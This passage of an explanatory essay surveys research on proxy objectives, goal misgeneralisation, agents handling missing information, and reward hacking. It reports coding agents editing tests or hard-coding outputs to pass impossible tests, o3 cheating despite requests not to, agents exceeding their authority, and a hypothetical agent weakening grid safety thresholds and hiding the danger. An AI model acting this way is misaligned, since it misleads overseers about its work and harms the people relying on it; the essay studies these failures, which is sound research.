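The condition about floors is easy to overlook. Suppose the ranking service starts at (3, 3, 3, 3) instead, with a utility of 12. The squares add up to only 36, so much of the budget is unused. The agent may use the remainder first and pass through (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3), where utility is 18.8. It then moves to the same endpoint as before and loses most of that gain. But utility at the endpoint is 14.1, so this time the service is still better off than when it started.

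How many attributes the proxy includes matters as well. If the proxy is the sum of the included attributes, the results are as follows, whichever attributes the designers choose:

| Attributes in the proxy | Final utility | Change from (1, 1, 7, 7) | Change from (3, 3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | −1.9 | +2.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 | +1.3 | +5.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 | +4.0 | +8.0 |

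So even in this simple world, the share of the objective that an agent must represent to leave its principal better off depends on how good the service already is. An agent that represents half of the objective improves a neglected service but makes a good one worse.

Neth uses a similar contrast to object that compactness is too weak to explain why optimising a proxy does harm. He imagines a world with two goods, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Utility is *x* + *y*, the floors are 0, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Compactness holds. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), with utility 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), with utility 4. In the second case the floor prevents a net loss for the principal, because the agent has only 2 units of beauty to sacrifice.

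If the floor for beauty were −1 instead of 0, the endpoint would be worth 3.3, and the agent would do harm from (2, 2) as well. With a floor of −10, the endpoint would be worth about −5.7. Theorem 2 guarantees that a low enough floor makes the result arbitrarily bad, but it does not show that real floors are that low. The payment company, for example, cannot have fewer than zero old records, and whether having none would be a disaster depends on what the company would suffer without them.

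Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. With such a function, every affordable state is at least as good as the limit, and the affordable states (ignoring the floors again) extend downwards without end. Yet an agent can still do plenty of harm when utility has a lower limit. Neth shows this by compressing the utility of happiness and beauty into the range between 0 and 1, without changing how it ranks states. The agent still ends in the same corner, which is still worse than (3, 3), but compactness no longer holds.

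Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is the right one for their conclusion that utility falls below any given level, since utility with a lower limit can't do that. But most principals are asking only whether the agent will leave them worse off than before.

### Neth's replacement conditions and his advice

Neth proposes two conditions that are closer to this question. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that an agent that maximises the proxy never ends in a best state. The ranking service satisfies the condition, since its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). But an agent can miss the best state without doing harm. Minimal Balance also holds when the agent starts from (3, 3, 3, 3), and in that case the agent helps.

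*Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse for the principal than the starting state. By Theorem 1, the agent ends in one of these states, so it leaves the principal worse off. Suppose the ranking service starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with a utility of 18. Without any diversity, the highest utility it could reach is 17.3, so Actual Balance holds, and the agent lowers utility to 14.1.

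However, Actual Balance fails at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16 and a service without diversity could still reach 17.3. The agent does harm from there too, so Actual Balance is enough for harm but not necessary. A weaker condition would cover both cases. The argument needs only that every feasible state with *all* the omitted attributes at their floors is worse than the start, because Theorem 1 puts all of them at their floors.

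Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already fairly well-rounded and things are usually the way they are for a reason. This is more plausible for a payment service that people have maintained for years than for a project that began yesterday. So the same agent, given the same instruction, may be dangerous in an old codebase and harmless in an empty one.

He also measures the loss from using a proxy in two ways. The *ideal* loss is the gap between the best feasible state and the agent's final state, which is 5.9 for the ranking service. The *actual* loss is the gap between the starting state and the final state, which is 1.9 from (1, 1, 7, 7) and −2.1 from (3, 3, 3, 3). If working out the true utility function and maximising it would reduce the principal's utility by more than the ideal loss, the principal does better with the proxy.

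Neth argues that coherent preferences don't make an agent safe, because an agent that satisfies the axioms of decision theory could still be maximising a utility function that rewards killing everyone. He thinks it can help if the principal revises the proxy from time to time. His most practical suggestion is "chill optimization", which means pursuing the best available proxy, watching whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stopping as soon as they get worse. For the ranking service, this would mean stopping near (5, 5, 5, 5).

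This is easier than measuring every attribute, but someone still has to notice the decline. Neth acknowledges that the effects of optimisation may appear late, that bad news may have other causes, and that an AI system may not let people switch it off. The effects of deleting records, for example, may appear late because the company may not miss them until a customer disputes an old charge.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

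*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that completing the list of attributes is not enough. It considers proxies that include every attribute and increase with each one, but weigh the attributes against one another differently than the principal does.

An agent with such a proxy moves towards the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. But the frontier contains very different states, and when the feasible states are bounded, each frontier state scores highest under some proxy of this kind. Cross and colleagues use this to prove that a complete proxy can bring human value down to a given level exactly when some state on the frontier is that bad. In one of their examples, a restaurant agent's proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With some weightings, the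 agent gives up satisfaction altogether and serves as many meals as it can.

An agent whose proxy includes every attribute its principal values, but with badly wrong weights, can do worse than one whose proxy omits half of them. If the ranking service's proxy includes all four attributes but gives ad revenue a hundred times the weight of each of the others, the agent ends very close to (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of about 10.3. It reached 14.1 when the proxy omitted diversity and well-being.

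Including every attribute does, however, rule out some outcomes. The agent will never choose (0, 0, 0, 0), because it can improve on that state without giving anything up. A complete proxy can produce the worst outcome only if there is a feasible state that no other state beats on every attribute and that itself beats no other. Cross and colleagues describe a rhombus-shaped set of feasible states that contains one, but they consider these shapes unnatural.

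A proxy can also include the right things but reward a means as though it were an end. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives an example with three states. The agent earns nothing in a waiting state, loses 1 in an intermediate state and earns a large reward in a goal state, which it can reach only through the intermediate one. After reaching the goal, it must wait a long time before it can try again.

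Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the wait lasts about a hundred steps, so an agent that keeps going round earns about 1 per step on average. The designers know that the intermediate state leads to the goal, so they give it a proxy reward of 5. The agent can then collect 5 per step in the proxy by staying there forever, compared with about 1 for going round. Its true reward for staying is −1 per step, the worst average possible.

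Van Roy describes a case of this. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. They inferred the reward from people's choices between clips of play. People preferred clips in which the player got closer to the key, and the trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The payment company uses passing tests in the same way, as a sign of the working software it wants.

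### How many errors are too many

Developers might accept that an agent's values will never match people's exactly, and settle for a low rate of disagreement. Cross and colleagues ask how low that rate would have to be. They imagine a world with a finite number of states, |*X*|, and a training process that guarantees the agent and its principals assign different values to at most a fraction β of those states. They call the agent's values *catastrophic* if the expected human value of the result falls to the lowest value in that world as the agent's power to optimise grows without limit.

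If people regard no state as perfect, catastrophic values can pass the test whenever β is at least 1/|*X*|. A single wrong value is therefore enough. In the paper's example, two trains approach a junction and the agent controls the two switches:

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
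| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

This agent is right about three of the four settings, but it chooses the one that causes a crash. Each additional switch doubles the number of settings. With 20 switches there are more than a million, and one wrong value can still be enough to make the agent choose a crash.

The threshold is higher if people regard some states as equally perfect. The agent's values must then be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one, or the agent might end up in a perfect state. In a world of 100 states, 40 of them perfect, this takes 41 errors, provided that people distinguish at least three levels of value. But in a continuous world, no rate of disagreement is low enough to rule out the worst state, however small the differences one tolerates. Cross and colleagues prove this by adding a thin spike to the human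 value function at its lowest point. The resulting function matches human values almost everywhere but peaks at the state people like least.

These proofs show that catastrophic values can pass a strict test, but they don't estimate how likely training is to produce such values. The paper says this too, and adds that the most natural proxies that pass such a test will probably be well aligned. A value function with a spike at the worst state would be a strange result of training. But the results do undermine the use of an error rate as a measure of safety. If the railway agent had valued a turn by train 1 at 0.6 instead of 0.4, it would have had the same error rate but would have sent both trains straight ahead. An agent that maximises a score chooses the state that scores highest, even if that score is an error, so safety depends on whether any error raises a bad state's score above those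 of the good ones.

Joar Skalse and colleagues reached a related result in 2022 for Markov decision processes, models in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. They call two reward functions *unhackable* if no change in behaviour raises the score on one while lowering it on the other. According to Cross and colleagues' summary, essentially no such pairs exist.

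The geometry in Van Roy's notes helps to explain why. One can describe any way of behaving by the share of time the agent spends in each state, and any reward function by the direction of change in those shares that increases reward fastest. If these directions differ even slightly for two reward functions, some small shift in behaviour will increase reward under one and reduce it under the other. This assumes that the agent can adjust its behaviour by small amounts in any direction. If the agent has only a few options, two different reward functions may well rank them all the same way. Even when a harmful shift is possible, the agent may not make it.

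### How much a safe objective would have to contain

In principle, one can measure in bits how much information a principal must convey to make an objective safe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a minimum for this amount. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brings them about. In their model, the principal fixes the objective in advance, and a very capable agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

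Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of behaviour, neither informed by the principal's wishes. One is also chosen without information about the environment, like the behaviour of a robot with an untrained neural network. The other is skilled pursuit of a goal unrelated to those wishes. They argue that the second typically performs far worse, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two levels.

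Random behaviour can be safe when an agent lacks the skill to do harm. An untrained robot, for example, will probably just fall over and lie there. In a similar hypothetical case, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it acts at random, it is unlikely to get a single change accepted, so it lacks the competence to cause a blackout. If it is very capable and has to minimise the number of outages, it may loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator that would have revealed the danger. Incompetence is a defence only where doing harm takes skill, though. Random commands are less safe on a live server where one short command erases a database.

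*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a different pair of reference points. The *baseline value* is the value of what happens if nobody deploys an agent, and the *orthogonal value* is that of a course of events unrelated to what people want. The paper measures how far an agent's performance drops from the first towards the second. A robot that breaks a vase falls slightly below the baseline. In the game *Minecraft*, an agent that turns a carefully built city into a random arrangement of blocks falls to the orthogonal value. This definition separates harm from imperfection, which a comparison with the best possible result cannot do. For example, when the ranking service starts at (3, 3, 3, 3), its agent finishes well short of the best state but above the baseline.

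The minimum number of bits in the earlier framework is a product of two factors:

*bits* ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the highest chance a capable agent would have of bringing about any single outcome if it tried. *D* depends on the gap between the safety threshold and what the agent would achieve with an unrelated goal, and grows roughly with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The formula divides by *p* because the principal doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective needs about a million fallbacks.

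For a coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of records, which is more data than any company could supply.

This estimate is probably far too high. *D* depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and an outcome's length matters only to the extent that it makes safe outcomes rarer. In the simplest version of the model, if one outcome in a thousand is safe and the agent must be safe half the time, *D* is about 4 bits. Even a billion fallbacks, at 4 bits each, would take about half a gigabyte, which is large for an instruction but not for a data set.

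The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Real preferences have patterns, so a short instruction such as "Keep the old records" can cover an enormous number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value. They argue that this needn't reduce the number of fallbacks, because the outcomes in a group may all be attainable or all unattainable together. That seems unlikely for a group such as "every future in which the records survive", because a capable agent could almost always reach some member of it. This would make *p* close to 1 and the minimum very small. The theorem thus shows that safety requires an impractical amount of information about preferences when they have no pattern, but leaves open how much it requires for preferences like ours.

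Their result about limited capability needs fewer assumptions. They consider an agent that balances its proxy score against staying close to a safe default way of behaving, with a setting for how hard it pursues the score. Some proxy and some setting will make the agent more valuable than the default, however few bits the principal conveys. This requires only that some versions of the default may in fact turn out better than others. A little information and mild optimisation then favour the better versions without leading the agent to extreme behaviour.

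The ranking service behaves similarly. From (1, 1, 7, 7), an agent too weak to push the proxy score beyond 10 would raise utility from 16 to 20, while a stronger agent with the same proxy would lower it to 14.1. The theorem shows only that a suitable setting exists, and finding it may require the missing knowledge of the principal's wishes. Related proposals include agents that hold the omitted attributes constant and "quantilizers", which choose at random from the best few per cent of actions.

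### Which of the assumptions hold for today's agents

Most of these theorems describe an agent that optimises without limit, which no real agent does. As Marklund and colleagues note, developers often stop training early, penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and deploy it with its parameters frozen. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising a score while it works, though it may behave as if it were. But some of the quantities an objective leaves out can be driven to their minimum without much optimisation. In the payment service, a few lines of code are enough to reduce the old records to zero, so an agent of ordinary ability can reach that minimum in an afternoon.

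The assumption of a fixed objective holds for a single job but not over longer periods. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that in practice people constantly revise objectives. An engineer who finds that the agent has deleted records will write a better instruction next time. During the job, however, the instruction usually stays the same, and the engineer may be away.

The assumption that trade-offs exist everywhere fits coding agents least well. Theorem 1 requires that giving up some of an omitted attribute always makes it possible to get more of an included one. But a test suite has a maximum score. Once every test passes, deleting more records gains the agent nothing, and there are many ways to reach that score with the records intact. The agent's choice among solutions then depends on what else it tries to minimise. If deleting the old records takes three lines of code and reading their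 dates correctly takes three hundred, an agent that prefers short solutions has a reason to delete them, even though both solutions get the same test score. A ranking service that pursues revenue is much closer to the model, because revenue has no ceiling and the service keeps the same metric for years.

In most of these models, the agent also knows exactly what its actions will do, whereas a coding agent may delete the old records without knowing they exist.

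## When the agent lacks the missing information

An agent unaware that the old records exist doesn't represent the omitted goal, so it would act the same way whatever the principal wanted. Two game-playing programs from the 2010s are good examples of this failure because each had only one source of information about what people wanted.

### A boat race and a paused game

In the video game *CoastRunners*, players race boats round a course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of the race, and used it to train an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn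 in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

The agent had only the score to go on, and the score would have been the same if the researchers had wanted a boat that circled in a lagoon. A human player already knows what a race is. OpenAI suggested giving agents similar knowledge by training them on many games, so that they could infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. It also warned that the inference could go wrong. For example, an agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant where the stakes are higher.

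The other program comes from Murphy's (2013) *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*. Murphy recorded himself playing Nintendo games for a short time, and the program looked through the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for values that tended to rise during the recording. It combined these values into an objective, on the idea that they would rise when a player was winning. It then tried out possible futures in a simulated console to find button presses that would raise the values further. It didn't learn by trial and error, though it is often listed as a case of reinforcement learning. The method worked well in *Super Mario Bros.*, where moving right, scoring and reaching a new level all raise some number.

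In *Tetris*, where players arrange falling blocks into complete rows, the program stacked the blocks badly and never completed a row. Murphy suspects this was because placing a block immediately earns a few points. The program paused the game just before the block that would have ended it, and never resumed play.

He intended the program to play well, but its objective rewarded only rising memory values. Some of these values, such as the position in the music, keep rising while a game is paused, and he thinks this may make pausing look like modest progress. The recording showed which numbers had gone up while a person played, but not what the person was trying to do. In *Bubble Bobble*, the program also paused when its prospects were poor, but once it found a good sequence of moves, it resumed and killed three monsters. Its objective did not distinguish this useful pause from the useless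 one in *Tetris*.

The form of the objective also limited what the program could represent. To win a fight in *The Karate Kid*, the player has to reduce the opponent's health, but the program could only track numbers that went up, so a longer recording would not have helped.

### CoinRun and two goals that looked the same

The boat had a faulty reward function. The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, where the reward function is correct, uses *CoinRun*, a simple game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player's character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only way to earn a reward.

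In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels of this kind, then tested it on levels where the coin was somewhere else. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" called for the same behaviour. The agent earned 10 points for achieving either goal and nothing for failing, so the rewards contained no evidence in favour of the coin. Which goal it learned therefore depended on factors other than the rewards, and Langosco and colleagues think that moving right was probably easier to learn. A check of the reward would expose the *CoinRun* agent, which scored badly once the coin moved, but not the boat, which scored well on the reward it had trained on.

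The researchers also tested whether the agent valued the coin. One part of the agent chose moves, and another estimated the remaining reward. These estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then altered the game so that the agent could pass through the wall at the end. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, even though its estimates were highest just before the wall. The two parts had learned different goals, neither of which was the coin.

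The agent's success rate is weak evidence that it seeks the coin, because an agent that just runs to the right will often hit a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that promotes its own remedy, trained a similar agent that got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

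Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. When Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, their agent learned to find coins anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept heading for the corner even after they began to place the cheese at random nearby. It relied less on the corner only when the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

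In another maze, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the researchers wanted it to seek yellow things or lines. The training mazes don't show which, so a person who had seen only those mazes would also have to guess.

### What language models already know

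A language model learns from text that people want to finish races, so it doesn't have to infer this from a score. Some people now argue that this kind of learning has largely solved the problem of telling a machine what we want. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom could reasonably write that a programmer who wanted an AI to promote happiness would have to define happiness in terms of mathematical operations and memory addresses. A language model doesn't need such a definition because it learns what "happiness" means from how people use the word. Developers can also train it on principles written in plain English. Careful defenders say the problem is now tractable but not solved, since models still fail in unfamiliar situations and people can still trick them into misbehaving.

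A model trained on thousands of discussions of databases can infer that a business running a payment service wants to keep its customer records, even if the engineer instructing it never mentions them. This general knowledge supplies part of the intended objective that the specified objective left out.

Since 2025, several research groups have removed details from software tasks to test how much of the missing information an agent can fill in.

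### How researchers withheld the details

Researchers can study agents that lack information by shortening real requests. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 reports of problems in public software projects and had the language model GPT-4o rewrite them with much less detail, often without the code and error messages. GPT-4o also played the user, answering questions using only what the full report contained. The shortened reports were vaguer than most real ones that lack information, but *Asking What Matters* (2026) notes that real reports do often omit how the software is set up, what it should do, or constraints on how to fix it.

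In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had people create the gaps in 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries. Each task has three to five pieces of information that are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The benchmark excludes any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of how short a quick stop is. Another refers to countries in the Middle East, and people disagree about which countries those are.

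*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of these experiments. Its 100 tasks are based on jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. (Several of the authors work for Upwork.) The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client who has the full requirements, but it must finish asking before it starts to build the software.

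### How often agents noticed and asked

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents notice missing information by giving them a random mix of full and shortened reports. When a neutral instruction said they could ask if anything was unclear, the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4, failed to ask about 44% of the shortened reports and asked unnecessarily about 8% of the full ones. When the instruction said that asking was critical to success, the model failed to ask about 18% of the shortened reports.

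Other models responded differently to encouragement. When told to check carefully that it had everything it needed, Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from missing 81% of the shortened reports to missing 9%, but it also began to query 24% of the full reports. Llama 3.1 70B, when encouraged, asked about nearly every report, whether or not anything was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instruction. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so the results exclude any gaps a model noticed later.

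Newer models also missed many gaps. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6's questions resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% in the software tasks. GPT-5.4's questions resolved 23% and 27%, respectively. Every model resolved less than half of the gaps in the software tasks.

An agent can't see many of these gaps at the start. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had tools for examining the databases, but only 11% without them. An agent may have to look through the data before it discovers that nobody has defined a "quick" pit stop, and by then it may have settled on its own definition. So asking the engineer questions before starting work would catch only some of the gaps.

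### What asking did to success

The two 2026 benchmarks measured how often agents completed the tasks with different amounts of information:

| Source and model | Without asking | Able to ask | Given everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.6, databases | near 0% | 39.3% | 90.7% |
| Trinh and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.6, software | near 0% | 9.4% | 69.1% |
| Trinh and colleagues: GPT-5.4, databases | near 0% | 17.3% | 86.0% |
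| Trinh and colleagues: GPT-5.4, software | near 0% | 1.3% | 67.3% |
| Li and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.0% | 49.0% | 75.0% |
| Li and colleagues: GLM-5.3 Flash | 5.0% | 39.0% | 71.0% |

(The figures from Trinh and colleagues count a task as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.)

The right-hand column shows that these agents could do most of the work once they had the information. The low figures in the middle column partly reflect how strict the tests were. A single unresolved gap fails a task in Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, and an agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four independent gaps will resolve all four only about 13% of the time. The researchers also selected tasks that agents almost never completed without help, so their results show how badly agents handle gaps they need to ask about, but not how common such gaps are in ordinary work.

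Li and colleagues instructed the agents to clarify important details, which probably helps explain the higher figures in their rows. Their experiment therefore measures how well agents ask and use the answers, but not whether they would have noticed a gap on their own. Even with this instruction, the best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks. Asking also didn't guarantee understanding, since depending on the model, agents later gave wrong answers about roughly 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

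Vijayvargiya and colleagues likewise found that every model did better when it was required to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. The quality of the questions also mattered. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there, while DeepSeek-v2 often asked for technical details that a user was unlikely to know.

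### Actions nobody asked for

These benchmarks score the work the agent delivers, so they can miss damage it does along the way, such as the loss of the old records.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, 2026) measures such side effects by counting how often agents exceed their authority on harmless tasks. Many of the scenarios come in two versions, which differ only in whether the prompt states what the user has authorised. The coding agent Claude Code exceeded its authority in 17.1% of these paired scenarios when the prompt lacked the statement, and in none when the prompt included it. The full study covers about 7,500 runs with four agent products. On every underlying model that the products shared, removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points.

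These rates may not match those in ordinary use, because Qu screened for scenarios that reveal differences in behaviour. But the paired comparison does isolate the effect of the missing statement. These agents mostly respected limits that they had in writing, so their problem differs from that of agents that can state a rule and break it anyway. Qu thinks, though, that when the prompt spells out the limits, an agent stops working out where the boundaries are and matches its actions to the text. If so, we can infer little from a perfect record with written limits about how the agent will treat unwritten ones.

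Auditors also have to decide which actions count as unrequested, and *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives them criteria. They classify each action as part of the request, a step needed to carry it out, an expansion of its scope or a destructive shortcut. They also consider what a reasonable user would expect to change and whether the action is easy to undo. By these criteria, deleting the old records without a backup is clearly a destructive shortcut.

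But a reasonable user's expectations don't include everything a particular company wants. Suppose the company's bank gave its live payment server a name that looks like a test server's. An agent that sends trial charges there has done what most reasonable users would expect, and might well pass the audit, but customers will still pay twice.

### Common purposes and private facts

Li and colleagues' experiment gives a rough measure of how much of a principal's intent a language model can infer. They asked agents questions about what the client wanted and gave half marks for partly correct answers. Without being able to talk to the client, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 41% and GLM-5.3 Flash about 35%. Some of the answers were in the materials supplied with the task, so not all of this was inference from general knowledge. Even so, the models understood a substantial part of what the client wanted.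 But software that meets two of a client's five requirements is usually no use to the client, and the models completed only 5% or 6% of the tasks.

The parts of an objective that a model can infer are mostly purposes that many people share. For example, businesses want to keep their records, and customers don't want to pay twice. People have written about these purposes so often that a model can apply them to a company it has never heard of. But it can't infer a fact or rule that is specific to one company and recorded nowhere the agent can look. For instance, it can't learn how many seconds a particular analyst means by "quick" from reading about motor racing.

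An agent can also make a sensible inference that is wrong because it doesn't know a private fact. Suppose a court has ordered the payment company to erase some of its old records by Friday, and only the company's lawyer and one manager know. An agent that preserves every record because businesses normally want this is working against its principal. The agent can use general knowledge to infer what most companies want, and this is a good guess about what this company wants until something unusual happens.

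The two kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse in an experiment. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder sometimes supplied missing details correctly from memory. They suggest that such guesses, or exposure to the test material during training, may have inflated some models' results on shortened reports. The projects in their experiment are public, so models may have read about them. Success on these projects doesn't show that a model could fill the same kind of gap in a company's private code.

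General knowledge can still help with private facts by showing an agent that it is missing one. A competent analyst doesn't know what threshold a client has in mind for a quick pit stop, but she knows that there must be one. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has processed thousands of refunds below $100 and should refer its first four-figure refund to a person. The agent doesn't need to know the company's policy on large refunds to suspect that there might be one. (When such a question is worth the interruption is a separate problem.)

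So the claim that language models have largely solved the problem of conveying intent is fairly convincing for common purposes. For private facts, it depends on whether the agent notices that something is missing, and the models in these experiments did so unreliably. Models may improve at this. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model with rewards for well-aimed questions, and it got better at both asking and completing tasks, including kinds of tasks it had not trained on. The strongest models of late 2026 may also notice more than those tested in the spring, but Li and colleagues' results don't show whether they do, because their agents had instructions to ask.

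Paying closer attention wouldn't help the agent with the bank's server, because the server's misleading name gives no hint that anything is wrong. A new human engineer would probably make the same mistake unless a colleague warned her.

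## When the agent knows the rule and breaks it

If a coding agent can recite the rule against editing tests but edits one anyway, it didn't lack information about the rule. If agents often behave this way, telling them more about what their principals want won't be enough to make them reliable.

Researchers have measured how much rules guide agents by giving agents the same tasks under different instructions. In most results, the rules guide the agents only partly, and how much they do varies greatly between tasks.

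### Tests that contradict the task

On an ordinary programming benchmark, a genuine solution and a trick can both pass the tests, so researchers have to inspect the code to tell them apart. To avoid this, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in *ImpossibleBench* so that no correct program could pass. In one task, the agent must write a function that counts certain whole numbers. The correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. In other tasks, the original test remains and a new one contradicts it. The agent is instructed to put the written description first and not to modify the tests, so an agent that passes has broken its instructions.

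The benchmark has 349 repair tasks from real software projects and 103 short programming problems, each in both versions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the short problems with one altered answer.

Models broke their instructions in different ways. On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their breaches. OpenAI's models often left the test files alone and wrote code that produced the outputs needed to pass. They obeyed the ban on editing but ignored the written description, which was supposed to take priority over the tests.

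A pass doesn't prove that the agent knew it was breaking its instructions. When the researchers hid the tests, very few agents passed, and most of those seemed to have written code flexible enough to cope with unexpected tests. Code that recognises one particular test and returns a special answer to it is much harder to explain as innocent.

Zhong and colleagues expected agents to cheat more on harder tasks, but found that the easier a task was in its original form, the more often agents cheated on the impossible version. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes another benchmark, by Kunvar Thaman, in which models that behave well on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder ones. The two findings are compatible. Every task in *ImpossibleBench* is impossible to pass without cheating, so extra difficulty gives an agent no further reason to cheat. But the agent still has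 to understand the code to find a trick that works, which is easier on easier tasks.

### What explicit prohibitions changed

For the short problems, Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of instructions, all of which banned editing the tests in capital letters. The loosest asked the agent both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest told it to examine the tests critically, and to stop and explain if it found a faulty one. On problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strictest, while the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%.

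METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had tried something similar in June 2025. After finding that models such as o3 cheated on a set of AI research tasks, it added different requests to the instructions to see whether they would stop. Rogero reproduces the results. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 70% with "Please do not reward hack". It was also 70% with a longer appeal that said the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease and asked for no shortcuts. The rate was 95% when METR asked the models to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

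All these rates are multiples of five, which is consistent with twenty runs for each wording. If there were twenty, the difference between 80% and 95% is only three runs, too few to conclude that mentioning the designer made things worse. But even the lowest rate was 70%, so none of the requests came close to working.

In the table below, the first five rows come from the contradictory tests in *ImpossibleBench*, and the last two come from METR's study. The last column gives the share of breaches that the change in instructions removed.

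| Model and task | Change | Before | After | Breaches removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short problems | Stricter wording | 92% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5, repair tasks | Stricter wording | 66% | 54% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, repair tasks | Stricter wording | 55% | 50% | 9% |
| GPT-5, repair tasks | A way to stop | 54% | 9% | 83% |
| o3, repair tasks | A way to stop | 49% | 12% | 76% |
| AI research task | "Please do not cheat" | 80% | 80% | 0% |
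| AI research task | "Please do not reward hack" | 80% | 70% | 13% |

The stricter wording worked far better on the short problems than on the repair tasks. This may be partly because the agents had more ways to break the rules on the repair tasks, where they could run commands and change files. On the short problems, they had no tools and could only submit code. Every version of the instructions banned editing the tests, so the table doesn't show the effect of the ban alone.

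The "way to stop" was a phrase that an agent could submit to report an error in the task, which ended the run at once. In the main experiment, the strict instructions told the agent to stop if a test was faulty, but an agent that stopped and explained the problem would be told that it had failed the tests and could try again, up to a limit of ten submissions. When GPT-5 and o3 had the option to end the run honestly, they usually took it. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

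This may also explain why Qu's coding agents, described in the previous section, never exceeded written limits. Those agents could finish their tasks within the limits. An agent may be less likely to follow a rule when obeying it means failing the task.

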